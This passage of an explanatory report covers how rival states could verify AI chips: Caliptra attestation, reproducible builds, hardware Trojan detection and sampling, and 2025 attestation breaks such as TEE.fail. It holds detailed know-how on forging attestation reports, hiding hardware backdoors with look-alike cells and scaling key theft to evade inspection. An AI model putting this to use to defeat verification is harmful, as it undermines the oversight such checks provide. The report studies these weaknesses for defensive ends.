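Caliptra improves on a single check at start-up by also tracking later firmware changes. Operators can update its firmware without restarting the machine, so a chip might start with version A, move to a flawed version B and end on a repaired version C. A report of the current version would show only C, although B could have left something harmful behind. Caliptra therefore also keeps a cumulative record, which it extends at every change by the same one-way rule as a Trusted Platform Module. A verifier with the log of changes can recompute the record and see that B ran. The record goes back only to the last cold start, so an inspector who wanted several months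 of history would have to collect reports during that time.

### Keys that the owner can renew

Caliptra follows the DICE scheme, with one useful addition. The factory burns a secret, S, into the chip's fuses in encrypted form, and the hardware decrypts it at each cold start. S produces the chip's factory identity, which the manufacturer certifies. The buyer can then burn in a random number of its own, r. Caliptra combines r with the secret it derived from S to get K0, and continues:

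`K1 = mix(K0, H(F1), d)`

`K2 = mix(K1, H(F2))`

Here `mix` is a keyed one-way function, F1 is the first piece of replaceable firmware, and F2 is the main firmware. The value d covers security settings, such as whether somebody has unlocked the chip for debugging. The chip derives its signing keys from these values, as in Google's DICE profile.

Someone at the factory who kept a copy of S could imitate the chip's factory identity but could not compute K0 without r. An inspectorate could therefore burn in r when the chips arrive and record each new identity. It would have to do this in person, because anyone who had S could register a forged identity over a network. A laboratory that could read S out of the fuses could presumably read r as well, so the method protects against a dishonest factory more than against a capable owner.

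Operators may soon be able to add their own certificates too. CHIPS Alliance's (2026) programme for an October conference included a presentation by engineers from Google and AMD on a method for installing identity certificates that do not depend on the manufacturer's. Caliptra's developers are expected to adopt the method. An international body could also use it to certify chips under its own authority.

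### Requiring a second signature

Caliptra's boot code checks two signatures on its firmware, the manufacturer's and the owner's. By default, it accepts any owner's key. It takes the owner's public key from the firmware file and includes the key's hash in the chip's certificates, so that a verifier can see whose key was used.

If the chip's designer has provided fuses for it, someone can burn the hash of an owner's key into the chip. The chip will then start only firmware signed by both that owner and the manufacturer. The boot code also rejects any manufacturer's key that the fuses mark as revoked. Unless someone has disabled the feature, it also rejects firmware older than the minimum version set in the fuses.

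The "owner" could be a foreign government or an inspectorate instead of the company that runs the data centre. If the fuses held that party's key, neither it nor the manufacturer could change Caliptra's firmware alone. This would remove one of the main objections to Nvidia's current system, which is that a single company can approve new firmware.

### Independent reviews

Publishing code does not ensure that anyone competent reads it. The Open Compute Project, an industry group for data-centre hardware, runs a review scheme called SAFE. Microsoft, which set up the scheme with Google, says each cloud company used to get its own security assurances from suppliers, and nobody else benefited.

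Under SAFE, a device maker hires an approved security company to review its device. Atredis Partners was one of the first three approved, and NCC Group and IOActive also carry out reviews. The reviewer starts from a threat model and scores the flaws it finds, but does not pass or fail the device, according to NCC Group. SAFE set no design requirements in its first years. In January 2026, a companion standard called SOLID added requirements for particular kinds of device, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture*.

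According to IOActive's *OCP S.A.F.E. Assessments*, a description of the review's scope and a signed short report become public. The report gives the firmware's hash and the severity of each finding after repairs and a retest. An inspector can compare the hash with an attestation report to confirm that a chip is running the reviewed version. The contract and the confidentiality agreement can stay private.

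Only the maker can submit the report, and it may delay publication or never publish, while telling its cloud customers about unrepaired flaws in confidence. A missing report could therefore mean that nobody reviewed the device or that the review went badly.

Caliptra's own review was more open than SAFE requires, because NCC Group published its full report on the boot code and firmware. A state that distrusted NCC Group could repeat the review with its own staff, since all the material is public. For closed GPU firmware, SAFE would at least give a hired laboratory a ready-made format for its findings.

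### Does openness help attackers?

Publishing Caliptra's design does, to some extent, help outsiders find flaws, including outsiders who want to exploit them. Caspia Technologies (2026), which sells AI-assisted tools for analysing circuits, ran one of them on the published design and reported 10 critical items and more than 50 high-priority findings. The problem it described in most detail was how easily a deliberately caused fault might push part of the circuit into a protected state. The findings are warnings from an automated tool, announced in a press release for that tool, and Caspia did not show that any of them leads to a working attack. But a hostile state could run similar software on the same files and keep the results secret.

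A flaw is more dangerous in hardware than in firmware, because developers can repair firmware with an update, but a flaw in the circuit or the permanent boot code stays in every chip already made. Publishing a corrected design also shows attackers where the flaw is in the older chips.

Secrecy is a poor defence against a state, though, because source code can leak and a laboratory can recover much from the chip itself. Caliptra's designers plan for this by advising chip makers to assume that any secret shared by all copies of a design will lose its value within "a number of quarters". Keeping a design closed also shuts out researchers who would report the flaws they found.

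OpenTitan's designers strengthened the chips because of attacks that the German research institute Fraunhofer AISEC carried out with Google, lowRISC and Nuvoton. Jacob Kabakci summarises the attacks in *Laboratory Security Evaluation of the OpenTitan Silicon Root of Trust*. The companies could have arranged such tests for a closed chip under a confidentiality agreement, so this is better evidence for the value of hostile testing than of publication. But publication lets each side of an agreement between rivals choose its own testers, which private testing does not. It makes sense to publish the design early and leave time for attacks on it before mass production begins.

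### Rebuilding the firmware and logging releases

Outsiders can check public source code against the firmware on a chip only if the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source and tools produce an identical file. Ordinary builds often aren't reproducible, for harmless reasons. For example, the compiler may write the date or the name of its working folder into the file. Developers have to remove these differences and specify the exact version of every tool.

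Each Caliptra firmware image contains a 20-byte identifier for the version of the source code it was built from, so inspectors know which source to download. The builder supplies this identifier and it could be wrong, so inspectors still have to compile the source and compare hashes.

Google publishes the finished program file of its firmware for confidential virtual machines, along with a signed statement of the file's hash. A customer can confirm that a machine started with that file. But Google does not publish the source code, so nobody outside the company can rebuild the file, and a customer who wants to check it for anything suspicious has to work backwards from machine code. Nvidia offers less than this for much of its GPU firmware.

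A reproducible build also does not reveal whether the manufacturer has signed a second, secret version for one target. A public release log can help. The manufacturer adds the hash of every release to a list that anyone can copy and nobody can alter unnoticed, and verifiers reject firmware that is not on it. The list is usually stored as a Merkle tree, which hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until a single value, the root, remains. The log's operator can prove that a release is among a million entries by supplying only about 20 hashes. If two verifiers compare roots for the same number of entries and the roots differ, the operator has shown them different lists.

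Engineers from Microsoft and the company KonaSense were due to present such a log at the October conference, according to CHIPS Alliance. Their version covers firmware for server-management controllers and lists each software package separately, so changing one package does not require reapproving the whole image. A log like this exposes a secret firmware release if somebody tries to use it.

### When the compiler is the problem

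Source code that looks clean can still produce a program with a backdoor, as Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, explained in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). A compiler, which turns source code into a program, is itself a program built by an earlier compiler. Thompson described a compiler altered to add a backdoor whenever it compiled the program that checks passwords. The altered compiler would also recognise its own source code and add both changes to any new copy of itself. The attacker could then delete every trace from the source, and each newly built compiler would still insert the backdoor.

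Reproducible builds do not expose a corrupted compiler if two inspectors download the same copy, because both will produce the same corrupted firmware and get the same hash.

David A. Wheeler set out a reply in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2005). Let s be the source code of the suspect compiler and A its program file, which should reproduce itself exactly when it compiles s. The inspector takes an unrelated compiler, T, and compiles twice:

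`B = T(s)`

`C = B(s)`

B's bytes will differ from A's because T translates code in its own way. But if T translates s faithfully, B does what s specifies, so C should be identical to A. If A contains a trick that is not in s, C will lack it and so differ from A. The test can miss the trick only if T, or the computer that runs it, contains a matching one.

Rival states are well placed to run this test, since each can supply a compiler that the other had no part in writing. Caliptra's developers write its firmware in Rust, which makes the test somewhat harder in practice. Rust has one dominant compiler, itself written mostly in Rust, so the inspectors would need an independent compiler that can build a particular version of that compiler.

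### Two states sign one file

Suppose State A's companies make AI accelerators containing Caliptra and run them in State A's data centres. State B wants to verify what those chips are doing. Both states download the same version of Caliptra's source code, compile it on their own computers with the same tools, and compare hashes of the compiled firmware. Each gets 7b40 (again an invented value).

The hashes match, so State A's manufacturer signs the file as the manufacturer and State B signs it as the owner. If State A had added a line to its copy, the hashes would have differed and State B would have refused to sign. The factory burns the hash of State B's key into the fuses. When a chip later reports 7b40, it also reports the hash of State B's key and whether the fuses require an owner's key.

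| Question | What each state knows after the hashes match |
|---|---|
| Did both states review the same source? | Yes |
| Does the signed file come from that source? | Yes, if the compiler is honest |
| Can either state replace the firmware alone? | No, if the boot code and fuses work as published |
| Is the source free of dangerous flaws? | Only as far as each state's reviewers could tell |
| Does the permanent boot code match the published version? | Unproved |
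| Did the factory make the published circuit? | Unproved |
| Does anyone else hold a copy of the chip's secret key? | Unproved |

State B can block a firmware update by refusing to sign it, but this doesn't shut the chips down, because they keep running the old version. It could, however, delay the repair of a flaw it had learned to exploit, so an agreement would need a deadline for objections and some way to settle them.

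The two signatures apply only to Caliptra's firmware and, through it, to the list of approved hashes for the rest of the chip. If State A's manufacturer keeps the accelerator's main firmware closed, State B can sign that firmware's hash without knowing what the firmware does. To find out, State B would have to demand the remaining source code, and the manufacturer would have the same reasons to refuse as Nvidia has now.

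Diverse compiling can settle most doubts about the compiler, and burning a fresh random number into the chip at delivery reduces the danger from a key copied at the factory. The boot code and the circuit are harder to check, because the factory fixes them in silicon and they may differ from the published versions that both states can read. A chip with altered boot code could report 7b40 whatever firmware it was running, and State B would have to examine the finished chips to rule that out.

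## Checking a finished chip against its design

Attestation does not measure the circuit that runs the firmware, so two states can agree on every line of Caliptra's firmware and still receive false reports if somebody has altered that circuit. A hardware backdoor, which engineers usually call a hardware Trojan, is a deliberate change to a chip's circuit that gives somebody a hidden ability. It might let any program read the chip's secret key or make the chip's random numbers predictable.

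The designer could put a backdoor in the original design. The design then goes as a file to a foundry, the factory that makes masks (stencils for printing circuits) from it and uses them to make chips. According to *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026), one person with access to the files could change them without the rest of the foundry knowing. Nobody had reported a hardware backdoor in practice when Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues wrote *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (2014), and much of the evidence about detection comes from changes that researchers designed themselves.

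A hardware backdoor that waits for a secret signal may never show up in tests, just like a hidden function in firmware. Measuring a chip's power use can expose extra circuitry, but typically only if it makes up at least a thousandth to a ten-thousandth of the design, according to *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015). In a chip with a billion logic gates, a change of fewer than about 100,000 gates would probably go undetected. An inspector who wants more assurance has to look at the circuit itself.

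### Forty changes in four chips

Digital chips consist largely of standard cells, small ready-made circuits that each perform one operation, such as reversing a signal. A library for one manufacturing process has hundreds of cell types. The design file gives the position of every cell on the chip, so in principle an inspector can photograph the chip and check each cell against the file.

Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested this in *Red team vs. blue team*, presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2023. Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office collaborated on the research. Moos had earlier designed four chips and had them manufactured on processes from 90 down to 28 nanometres (nm), so the team had both the chips and their design files. Because the researchers couldn't add backdoors to finished chips, Moos altered the design files instead, and colleagues looked for mismatches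 without knowing what had changed or where, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*.

The researchers prepared the chips with chemical and mechanical methods and took several thousand images of the lowest layers with a scanning electron microscope. Software then aligned the images with the design files and compared them cell by cell. It found 37 of the 40 changes and raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells.

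In 24 of the changes, six per chip, Moos had swapped one standard cell for another. Dorschel and colleagues give the results for these:

| Process | Swaps found | Swaps missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 6 | 0 | 136 |
| 65 nm | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 40 nm | 6 | 0 | 11 |
| 28 nm | 3 | 3 | 343 |

All three misses were on the 28 nm chip, which has the smallest features and where the method caught only three of six swaps. Six swaps are too few for a reliable rate, but AI chips are much closer to this chip in manufacturing process than to the others. Nvidia's H100 is made on a process several generations more advanced than 28 nm.

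Dorschel and colleagues later reanalysed the images on a laptop in about 5 hours for the 90 nm chip and 26 for the 28 nm chip, including a few hours of manual checking. They describe the running times as comparable to the original study's, so computing time was not the main obstacle. Preparing and photographing the chips took additional time, and they note that it requires expensive equipment and long hours from skilled operators. On the 28 nm chip, a speck of dust could also hide a whole row of cells. The Bochum researchers expected better results with a clean room and a microscope built for imaging chips.

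False alarms would be a serious burden on a large chip. The study averaged about one for every 3,000 cells, so a chip with a billion cells would produce more than 300,000, and somebody would have to examine each one. Caliptra, with about 1.6 million gates, is closer to the size of the whole Bochum experiment. Inspectors could reasonably check all of it, but they would also need to check its connections to the rest of the chip. Baker and colleagues warn that a genuine root of trust could be a decoy that controls nothing.

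### Cells that look the same

The Bochum study left open whether a better microscope would have caught the three missed swaps. To find out, Dorschel and colleagues, including several members of the original team, compared the patterns of vias, the vertical metal connections that appear as bright dots in the images. They combined 50 examples of each cell type so that dirt and noise in any one image had little effect.

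The new method found all 24 swaps and cut the false alarms on the 28 nm chip from 343 to 91, so part of the original problem was the analysis. On the 65 nm chip, however, it mistook bright flecks for vias and produced more than 5,000 false alarms.

The rest came from the cells themselves. The 28 nm library contained five pairs of cells that do different things but have identical via patterns, so a sharper image of the vias would not tell them apart. The 90 nm and 40 nm libraries had one such pair each, and the 65 nm library had some that were nearly identical. Most of the pairs were logical opposites, such as a cell that passes a signal on and one that reverses it.

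A few of these cells are enough to defeat a chip's security. Dorschel and colleagues altered layouts of Ibex, an open-source processor core that OpenTitan uses, by replacing three cells in a 65 nm version and two in a 28 nm version. The altered processor treated every program as fully privileged, so any program could have read secret keys or bypassed secure boot. The researchers tested this only in simulation and did not manufacture the chips. Their backdoor would also be noticeable as soon as a forbidden operation succeeded, and a version that stayed inactive until triggered would need many more changed cells.

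The researchers expect look-alike cells to become more common as features shrink. That is plausible, but they examined only one library at 28 nm and none below it. The remedy is to leave such cells out of the design. When the researchers barred the nine cell types in the five identical pairs from the 28 nm design, the chip's area, timing and power use each worsened by less than 0.05 percent. An attacker could still insert one of the barred cells, but it would no longer resemble the cell that belonged there. An agreement could require this of new AI chips, but it would not help with chips already made.

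### Wiring layers and doping

An electron microscope images only surfaces, so inspectors have to remove material to reach the circuit, which destroys the chip. The Bochum team saved effort by photographing only the lowest layers, where the cells are. Their images leave out the wiring above, where somebody could reroute a signal without changing any cells.

Modern chips have up to 100 layers. Baker and colleagues suggest speeding up the work by stripping each copy of the chip down to a different layer and scanning all the copies at once, or by using microscopes with many beams. Both options cost more, and the first uses up more chips. Inspectors could also limit the scan to the security circuits.

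Some changes don't alter the shapes of the cells and wires. Foundries add small amounts of other elements to silicon, a step called doping, to control how each transistor conducts. In 2013, Becker and colleagues showed that changing the doping of existing transistors could create a backdoor without adding any circuitry. They tried it on the design of the random number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. They wrote that the altered circuit "appears legitimate on all wiring layers", as quoted in Threatpost's *Researchers Develop Undetectable Hardware Trojans*, and concluded that it would pass close optical inspection.

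A year later, Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues (2014) showed in *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* that an electron microscope can detect such changes. They took a chip whose circuits depended on the same trick, stripped it down to the metal contacts just above the transistors, and could tell all four combinations of doping apart. But imaging that layer can take up to 16 times as many pictures as imaging a wiring layer. Dorschel and colleagues think doping-sensitive images of an entire chip would be costly and hard to obtain at a consistent quality. A state that suspected a particular random number generator could probably afford to check it this way, but checking a whole GPU would be much harder.

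### Infrared and X-ray inspection

If an inspection destroys a chip, that chip can't later send reports from a data centre. Andrew Huang, a hardware engineer, developed a method for inspecting the chip that is in use. It relies on silicon becoming transparent to infrared light at wavelengths a little above 1,000 nm. *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (Huang, 2023) describes how a digital camera without its infrared filter can photograph a circuit through the back of the chip while the chip is still on its board. The package has to leave the back of the silicon exposed, and a GPU would at least need its cooling equipment removed.

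The long wavelength limits the detail to about a micrometre (1,000 nm). A logic gate on a 28 nm process is about 0.8 micrometres tall, so the images show memory blocks and other large structures but not individual gates. Huang therefore combines the camera with a self-test, in which the chip computes a checksum that depends on its internal state. A backdoor that faked the right checksum would need extra circuitry, and Huang roughly estimates that the test could be made demanding enough for this circuitry to show up in infrared. The designer has to build the test into the chip from the start. The images would not show the two-cell change to Ibex, so detecting it would depend on how well the test covered those cells.

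X-rays can show far more. In ptychography, researchers scan a chip with overlapping spots of X-ray light and compute an image from how the light scatters. A team at Switzerland's Paul Scherrer Institute improved the resolution from 15 nm in 2017 to 4 nm in 2024, enough to see individual transistors in a commercial chip made on a 7 nm process. Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024) reports that the image took 40 hours to record and that upgrading the X-ray source could in theory reduce this to one hour. Holler's *Instrumentation for high-resolution 3D imaging via X-ray ptychography at the SLS* (January 2026) still gives 4 nm as the team's latest figure.

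That image covered only a tiny piece of a chip. In *Three-dimensional imaging of integrated circuits with macro- to nanoscale zoom*, Holler, Odstrcil and Guizar-Sicairos (2019) used a related technique for flat samples to image an entire chip volume and then zoom in on chosen regions, which would suit an inspector interested mainly in the root of trust. The sample still has to be thin, so a packaged GPU would probably not survive the preparation in working order. Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues acknowledge in *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography* (2025) that the method is too slow for inspecting chips on a large scale.

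Their X-rays come from a synchrotron, a particle accelerator the size of a large building. Researchers at the US standards agency NIST have built a much smaller instrument around an electron microscope. Fonseca, Levine and colleagues report a resolution of 75 to 80 nm on a 130 nm chip thinned to six layers (*Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector*, 2026). They imaged about 1,200 cubic micrometres in just over 10 hours, compared with about 240 hours using their previous detector. At that rate, one square millimetre of the same thinned circuit would still take more than three years.

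| Method | Finest detail | Effect on the chip | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electron microscope | A few nanometres | Destroys it | Preparation, many layers |
| Infrared camera | About 1,000 nm | None | Cannot see single gates |
| Commercial X-ray tools | 300 to 1,000 nm | None in principle | Cannot see single gates on modern chips |
| NIST's laboratory X-ray | 75 to 80 nm | Thins it | Very small volumes |
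| Synchrotron X-ray | 4 nm | Requires a thin sample | Few sites, slow |

According to Huang, neither infrared light nor X-ray ptychography can detect doping changes, so electron microscopy is the only method discussed here that has revealed them.

### How many chips to inspect

Because close inspection destroys chips, inspectors have to work with a sample. Suppose somebody has altered a fraction p of the chips and the inspectors pick n at random. Each pick misses the altered chips with probability 1 − p, so the chance of including at least one is

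`P = 1 − (1 − p)^n`

To have a 95 percent chance of including at least one altered chip, a random sample must contain at least `ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)` chips, where p is the fraction altered. That is 299 chips if 1 percent are altered and 2,995 if 0.1 percent are. At the $30,000 per H100 that Baker and colleagues use, the destroyed chips would cost about $9 million in the first case and $90 million in the second.

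A verifier may not need to detect such small fractions. If a violation would take 5,000 altered chips in a data centre of 100,000, p is 5 percent and a sample of 59 is enough. The inspectors must choose the chips themselves, because an owner who chose them would hand over unaltered ones.

These figures assume that inspectors recognise every altered chip they examine. If they recognise each one with an independent probability d, then pd replaces p in the formula:

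| Chance of recognising an altered chip | Sample if 1% are altered | Sample if 0.1% are altered |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 299 | 2,995 |
| 90% | 332 | 3,328 |
| 50% | 598 | 5,990 |
| 10% | 2,995 | 29,956 |

The table is too optimistic for many backdoors, because examining more chips helps only when the cause of a miss varies from chip to chip. Dust varies in this way, since it hides different cells on different chips. But a look-alike cell is the same on every chip, so a method that cannot detect it on one chip will not detect it on the others. If there is a 50 percent chance that the inspectors' method cannot see the change, the overall probability of finding it is `0.5 × (1 − (1 − p)^n)`. With 299 chips and p at 1 percent, that is about 48 percent, and a larger sample cannot raise it above 50 percent.

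This limit matters more because foundries print many chips from one set of masks, so a change to the masks appears in every chip made with them. One thorough comparison could then be enough, provided the method can detect the change. To alter only 1 percent of production, a foundry would need a second set of masks or some way of altering chips individually. It might do this to the chips going to a particular customer, and a sample drawn from all customers' chips could then miss the altered batch.

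A clean sample from the factory also doesn't rule out later tampering. Somebody could alter or replace chips during shipping, or the owner could do it years later. Inspectors would have to take further samples from working data centres, and even those would show only the condition of the chips on the day they were sampled.

### Who supplies the design?

The Bochum team had a reliable reference because one of its members had designed the chips. For an H100, the design file would have to come from Nvidia. If Nvidia or one of its employees had put a backdoor in the design, the finished chip would still match the file. Dorschel and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the design is trustworthy when it leaves the designer, but a verifier in an agreement between rivals can't assume that.

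Comparing chips with one another does not require a design file, but it reveals only differences between them, so it would miss a backdoor present in every chip.

Baker and colleagues divide the task into two checks. The finished chip has to match the layout, the file that gives the position of every cell and wire, and the layout has to match a circuit description that people can examine for backdoors. To do the second check, inspectors could work backwards from the layout to the circuit, or rerun the design software and compare the results. Rerunning the software is harder than rebuilding firmware, because it may not produce the same layout twice and can use 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores for one design.

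Publishing the circuit description, as Caliptra does, lets a rival state look for backdoors in it. But each manufacturer turns that description into its own layout using a foundry's cells, so the state would still need a particular chip's layout to check the finished chip. Nvidia would be even less willing to hand over a GPU's layout than its firmware, and the foundry would want to protect its cell library. The US government might also forbid the transfer.

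Baker and colleagues list two alternatives to openness. The verifier could rely on a designer and a foundry it trusts, as the US Department of Defense does for some of its own chips. That is practical for a small monitoring device, but rivals are unlikely to agree on one supplier for their most advanced AI chips. Alternatively, the manufacturer could disclose the design confidentially, for a comparison that reveals little beyond the result.

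A confidential comparison might run on an offline computer in a guarded room. The manufacturer would load the layout, the inspectors would load their microscope images, and the program would release only the number of mismatches. The inspectors would then need to examine the mismatches, most of them false alarms, and each one would reveal a small part of the design. Limiting how many they could examine would protect the manufacturer, but it would also give a cheat a reason to produce chips that raise many false alarms.

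A state's laboratory could recover much of the layout from the chips anyway, and Baker and colleagues note that thieves have reportedly already taken much of the leading AI chip makers' design data. The manufacturer's objection is still reasonable, because the layout would save a rival years of work, but it concerns cost and time more than secrecy.

Both sides have to trust the chips in the computer that runs the comparison, which raises the original problem again. Baker and colleagues accept that confidential computing can protect such a disclosure only on hardware the verifier already has other reasons to trust. The two sides could use simple, older processors, which are easier to inspect, and run the same comparison on machines from different suppliers. If one machine had a backdoor that hid mismatches, it would report fewer of them than the other, unless both suppliers had planted the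 same backdoor.

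## Two failures of server-processor attestation in 2025

Nvidia's confidential mode needs a protected virtual machine on an Intel or AMD server processor, and a confidential comparison of chip layouts would need a protected processor too. The verifier relies on the processor's attestation report to learn which program is running. In 2025, researchers defeated this protection in two ways. A team at Google found that AMD processors did not check updates properly, a flaw that AMD could repair. Researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix took attestation keys from Intel machines in a physical attack they named TEE.fail. Nobody can repair the weakness it exploits in processors already sold.

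### AMD's microcode check

Microcode is the set of instructions inside a processor that determines how it carries out a program's commands. Manufacturers correct faults in finished chips by issuing new microcode, which the computer loads each time it starts. The processor should accept only microcode that the manufacturer has signed.

AMD describes the flaw, CVE-2024-56161, as improper signature verification in the part of the processor's read-only memory that loads microcode. Google attributes it to an insecure hash function, in a notice that Solar Designer (2025) passed on to a security mailing list in *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability*. A signature usually covers a file's hash instead of the whole file, so it offers little protection if someone can make a different file that passes as having the same hash. The Google team could write its own microcode without AMD's signing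 key, and the processors would accept it as AMD's.

The researchers published a harmless demonstration patch that makes the processor's random number instruction always return 4. The patch also marks the number as invalid, so correctly written programs ignore it. Malicious microcode could have read or altered the contents of virtual machines protected by SEV-SNP, AMD's confidential-computing technology.

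An attacker needed administrator control of the host computer but no physical access or special equipment. A cloud company can limit how many of its staff have such control, but in an inspection, the owner under suspicion has it on every machine.

Before the repair, a remote verifier would probably have detected nothing, because the processor was genuine and its attestation key was intact. No firmware version without the flaw existed yet, so even a verifier that required the latest firmware would have accepted the machine.

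Google reported the flaw to AMD on September 25, 2024. AMD gave its customers a fix on December 17, and the two companies told the public on February 3, 2025. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* reported no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. But a large data-centre owner could have received the confidential fix more than six weeks before an inspector learned of the flaw. An agreement would need to require manufacturers to warn the verifier at least as early as they warn the companies under inspection.

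### Recognising a repaired machine

AMD can't rewrite the read-only memory in chips it has already sold, so it delivers the repair through an update to the BIOS, the start-up firmware stored on the motherboard. The update contains new microcode and, on some models, new SEV-SNP firmware. Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026) warns that operating-system updates alone cannot fully fix the flaw and that each computer's manufacturer has to supply the BIOS update. The flaw affects five generations of AMD's processor design, Zen 1 to Zen 5. AMD added Zen 5 to its notice in April 2025, two months after the first announcement.

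An attestation report from a machine with SEV-SNP lists the version numbers of the machine's security components. Google Cloud tells customers to look for at least version 4 of the bootloader, 24 of the SEV-SNP firmware and 219 of the microcode. Minimum versions differ between processor models, so a verifier has to know which model the report came from.

An unrepaired machine should not be able to pass by claiming a newer version, because AMD ties the signing key to the version. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, describe how this works. Each chip has its own root secret. Its permanent boot code hashes that secret repeatedly, fewer times for newer firmware, and gives the firmware only the result. In a simplified form with one component, let s255 be the root secret and s(v) the value for version v. Then

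`s(v) = H(s(v+1))`

Firmware at version 24 receives s(24) and can hash it to get s(23), but firmware at version 23 cannot compute s(24) from s(23). AMD issues a certificate for each version's key, so a machine running version 23 could put the number 24 in a report but could not sign the report with the matching key. The verifier can therefore set a minimum version and reject every report from older firmware.

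However, Shen and Qin found that this test fails on EPYC Milan, AMD's first generation of processors with SEV-SNP. They extracted a chip's root secret using software alone. Anyone with this secret can compute the key for every version and forge reports for firmware that the chip isn't running. Like the Google team's attack, theirs required administrator control of the host. It also required the ability to change the firmware stored on the motherboard, which an owner has.

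Shen and Qin reported the two parts of their attack to AMD in January and April 2026. The microcode flaw can be repaired, but a verifier can't be sure that a Milan machine reporting version 24 has the repair, because its owner may have extracted the root secret and forged the report. As with DICE, a later update can't restore trust in a chip whose root secret has leaked. Shen and Qin demonstrated the attack only on Milan, so a cautious verifier could refuse reports from Milan processors and still accept later generations.

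### TEE.fail

TEE.fail requires physical access to the server. SecurityWeek reports that the researchers put a device between the processor and its memory to study the data passing between them. That data is encrypted, but if the processor writes the same value to the same address twice, the encrypted version is the same both times. An observer who cannot decrypt the memory can therefore still recognise repeated values, and the researchers used this to recover secret keys.

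*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that the attack setup costs under $1,000, using second-hand equipment and basic soldering tools. Earlier research had put the cost at around $170,000. Either sum is trivial for a state, but the lower one also brings the attack within reach of a small company or a single dishonest technician. Two attacks disclosed shortly before, WireTap and Battering RAM, had worked only on servers with an older type of memory.

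The Intel machines had every available security update and Intel's best rating, "UpToDate". With a key from one of them, the researchers could sign any report on an unprotected computer. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a review by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, says that one of their forgeries contained nonsensical measurements and still passed Intel's checks at the highest level of trust. A verifier that compared the measurements with reference values would have rejected that report, but a forger could copy in the expected values. The verifier would then have seen a valid signature, a genuine Intel certificate and up-to-date firmware.

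The result for AMD was less severe. Chuang and colleagues recovered signing keys belonging to software inside a protected virtual machine on a Zen 5 processor, AMD's newest design at the time, but did not report taking the processor's own attestation key. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) explains that Intel's attestation keys are exposed because they pass through main memory. Even so, if an inspectorate placed a monitoring program on an AMD server and the program signed its logs, the server's owner might be able to steal the program's key and forge the logs.

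### How a forged processor report undermines the GPU's

The researchers used a genuine report from a GPU in a different computer to pass Nvidia's attestation while running GPU work without protection. They did not break into an Nvidia GPU or extract any of Nvidia's keys.

This was possible because, on the Intel and Nvidia systems that Asad and Grunseid tested, the verifier checks two reports, the processor's report on the virtual machine and the GPU's report on itself. According to *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, the GPU's report does not identify the virtual machine using the GPU. The verifier relies on the program in the virtual machine to request a report from the right GPU, and it trusts that program because of the processor's report. If the processor's report is false, the program may not exist, and the GPU supplying the second report could be anywhere.

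TEE.fail does not let an owner invent GPUs, which would require false certificates from Nvidia. Each GPU also signs with its own key, so a verifier that records GPU identities would notice if one GPU signed reports for two machines at the same time. The attack mainly destroys the evidence about what real GPUs are doing. An owner could train a forbidden model on GPUs that all send true reports about their firmware, while forged processor reports show an approved program in control.

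A GPU report that named the virtual machine it served would make borrowing harder, but the owner could still forge a processor report for a virtual machine of that name.

### Repair, revocation and scale

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and Xeon 6 processors as affected. Intel still considers such physical attacks out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations. Neither company broke a promise, because both had excluded these attacks before anyone demonstrated them.

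Intel has told the researchers that it cannot change the memory encryption in existing processors with a microcode update. Its earlier technology for PCs prevented this kind of attack by varying the encryption with every write, but it protected only 512 megabytes of memory. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel gave up this protection to support as much as a terabyte on servers, and they call for research on encryption that offers both the protection and the capacity. Sakurai wrote in September 2026 that waiting for a robust hardware fix was not realistic that year.

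| | AMD microcode flaw | TEE.fail on Intel processors |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker needs | Administrator access | The machine, and equipment costing under $1,000 |
| Repair | New microcode and BIOS | None for existing processors |
| Use of revocation | The verifier can refuse all unrepaired versions | Intel can revoke a machine's certificate if somebody identifies the machine |
| Reach of one success | The same microcode can work on every processor of that model to which the attacker has administrator access | One machine's key, usable to sign reports on any number of computers |

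Revocation is much less useful against TEE.fail because the verifier has no version number to refuse. A forged report looks the same as a true one. A verifier might become suspicious if one Intel identity appeared in several places at once, but an owner could avoid suspicion by using each stolen key for only one machine. Intel's factory reset, which gives a machine a new identity, can help an honest owner who thinks somebody has stolen a key, but a dishonest owner could repeat the attack afterwards.

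Giving each machine a separate key would delay a state that wanted false reports to cover 5,000 GPUs by a few months at most. With eight GPUs in each server, the state would need keys from 625 servers. The attack takes about 15 minutes per machine, according to the review by the Ritual engineer, so attacking all 625 would take about 156 hours. Even if preparing each server took a technician a full day, a team of ten would finish in about 63 working days. The state could do this work before the verifier asked for its first report.

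An owner could have exploited the AMD flaw across many servers faster than TEE.fail, because software can be installed on thousands of servers at once. But AMD's repair can be installed just as quickly, and the verifier can insist on it. TEE.fail is the worse problem for a long agreement, because the processors remain vulnerable for as long as they are in use, and AI servers bought in 2025 may still be running when an agreement comes into force.

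### Vouching for the building

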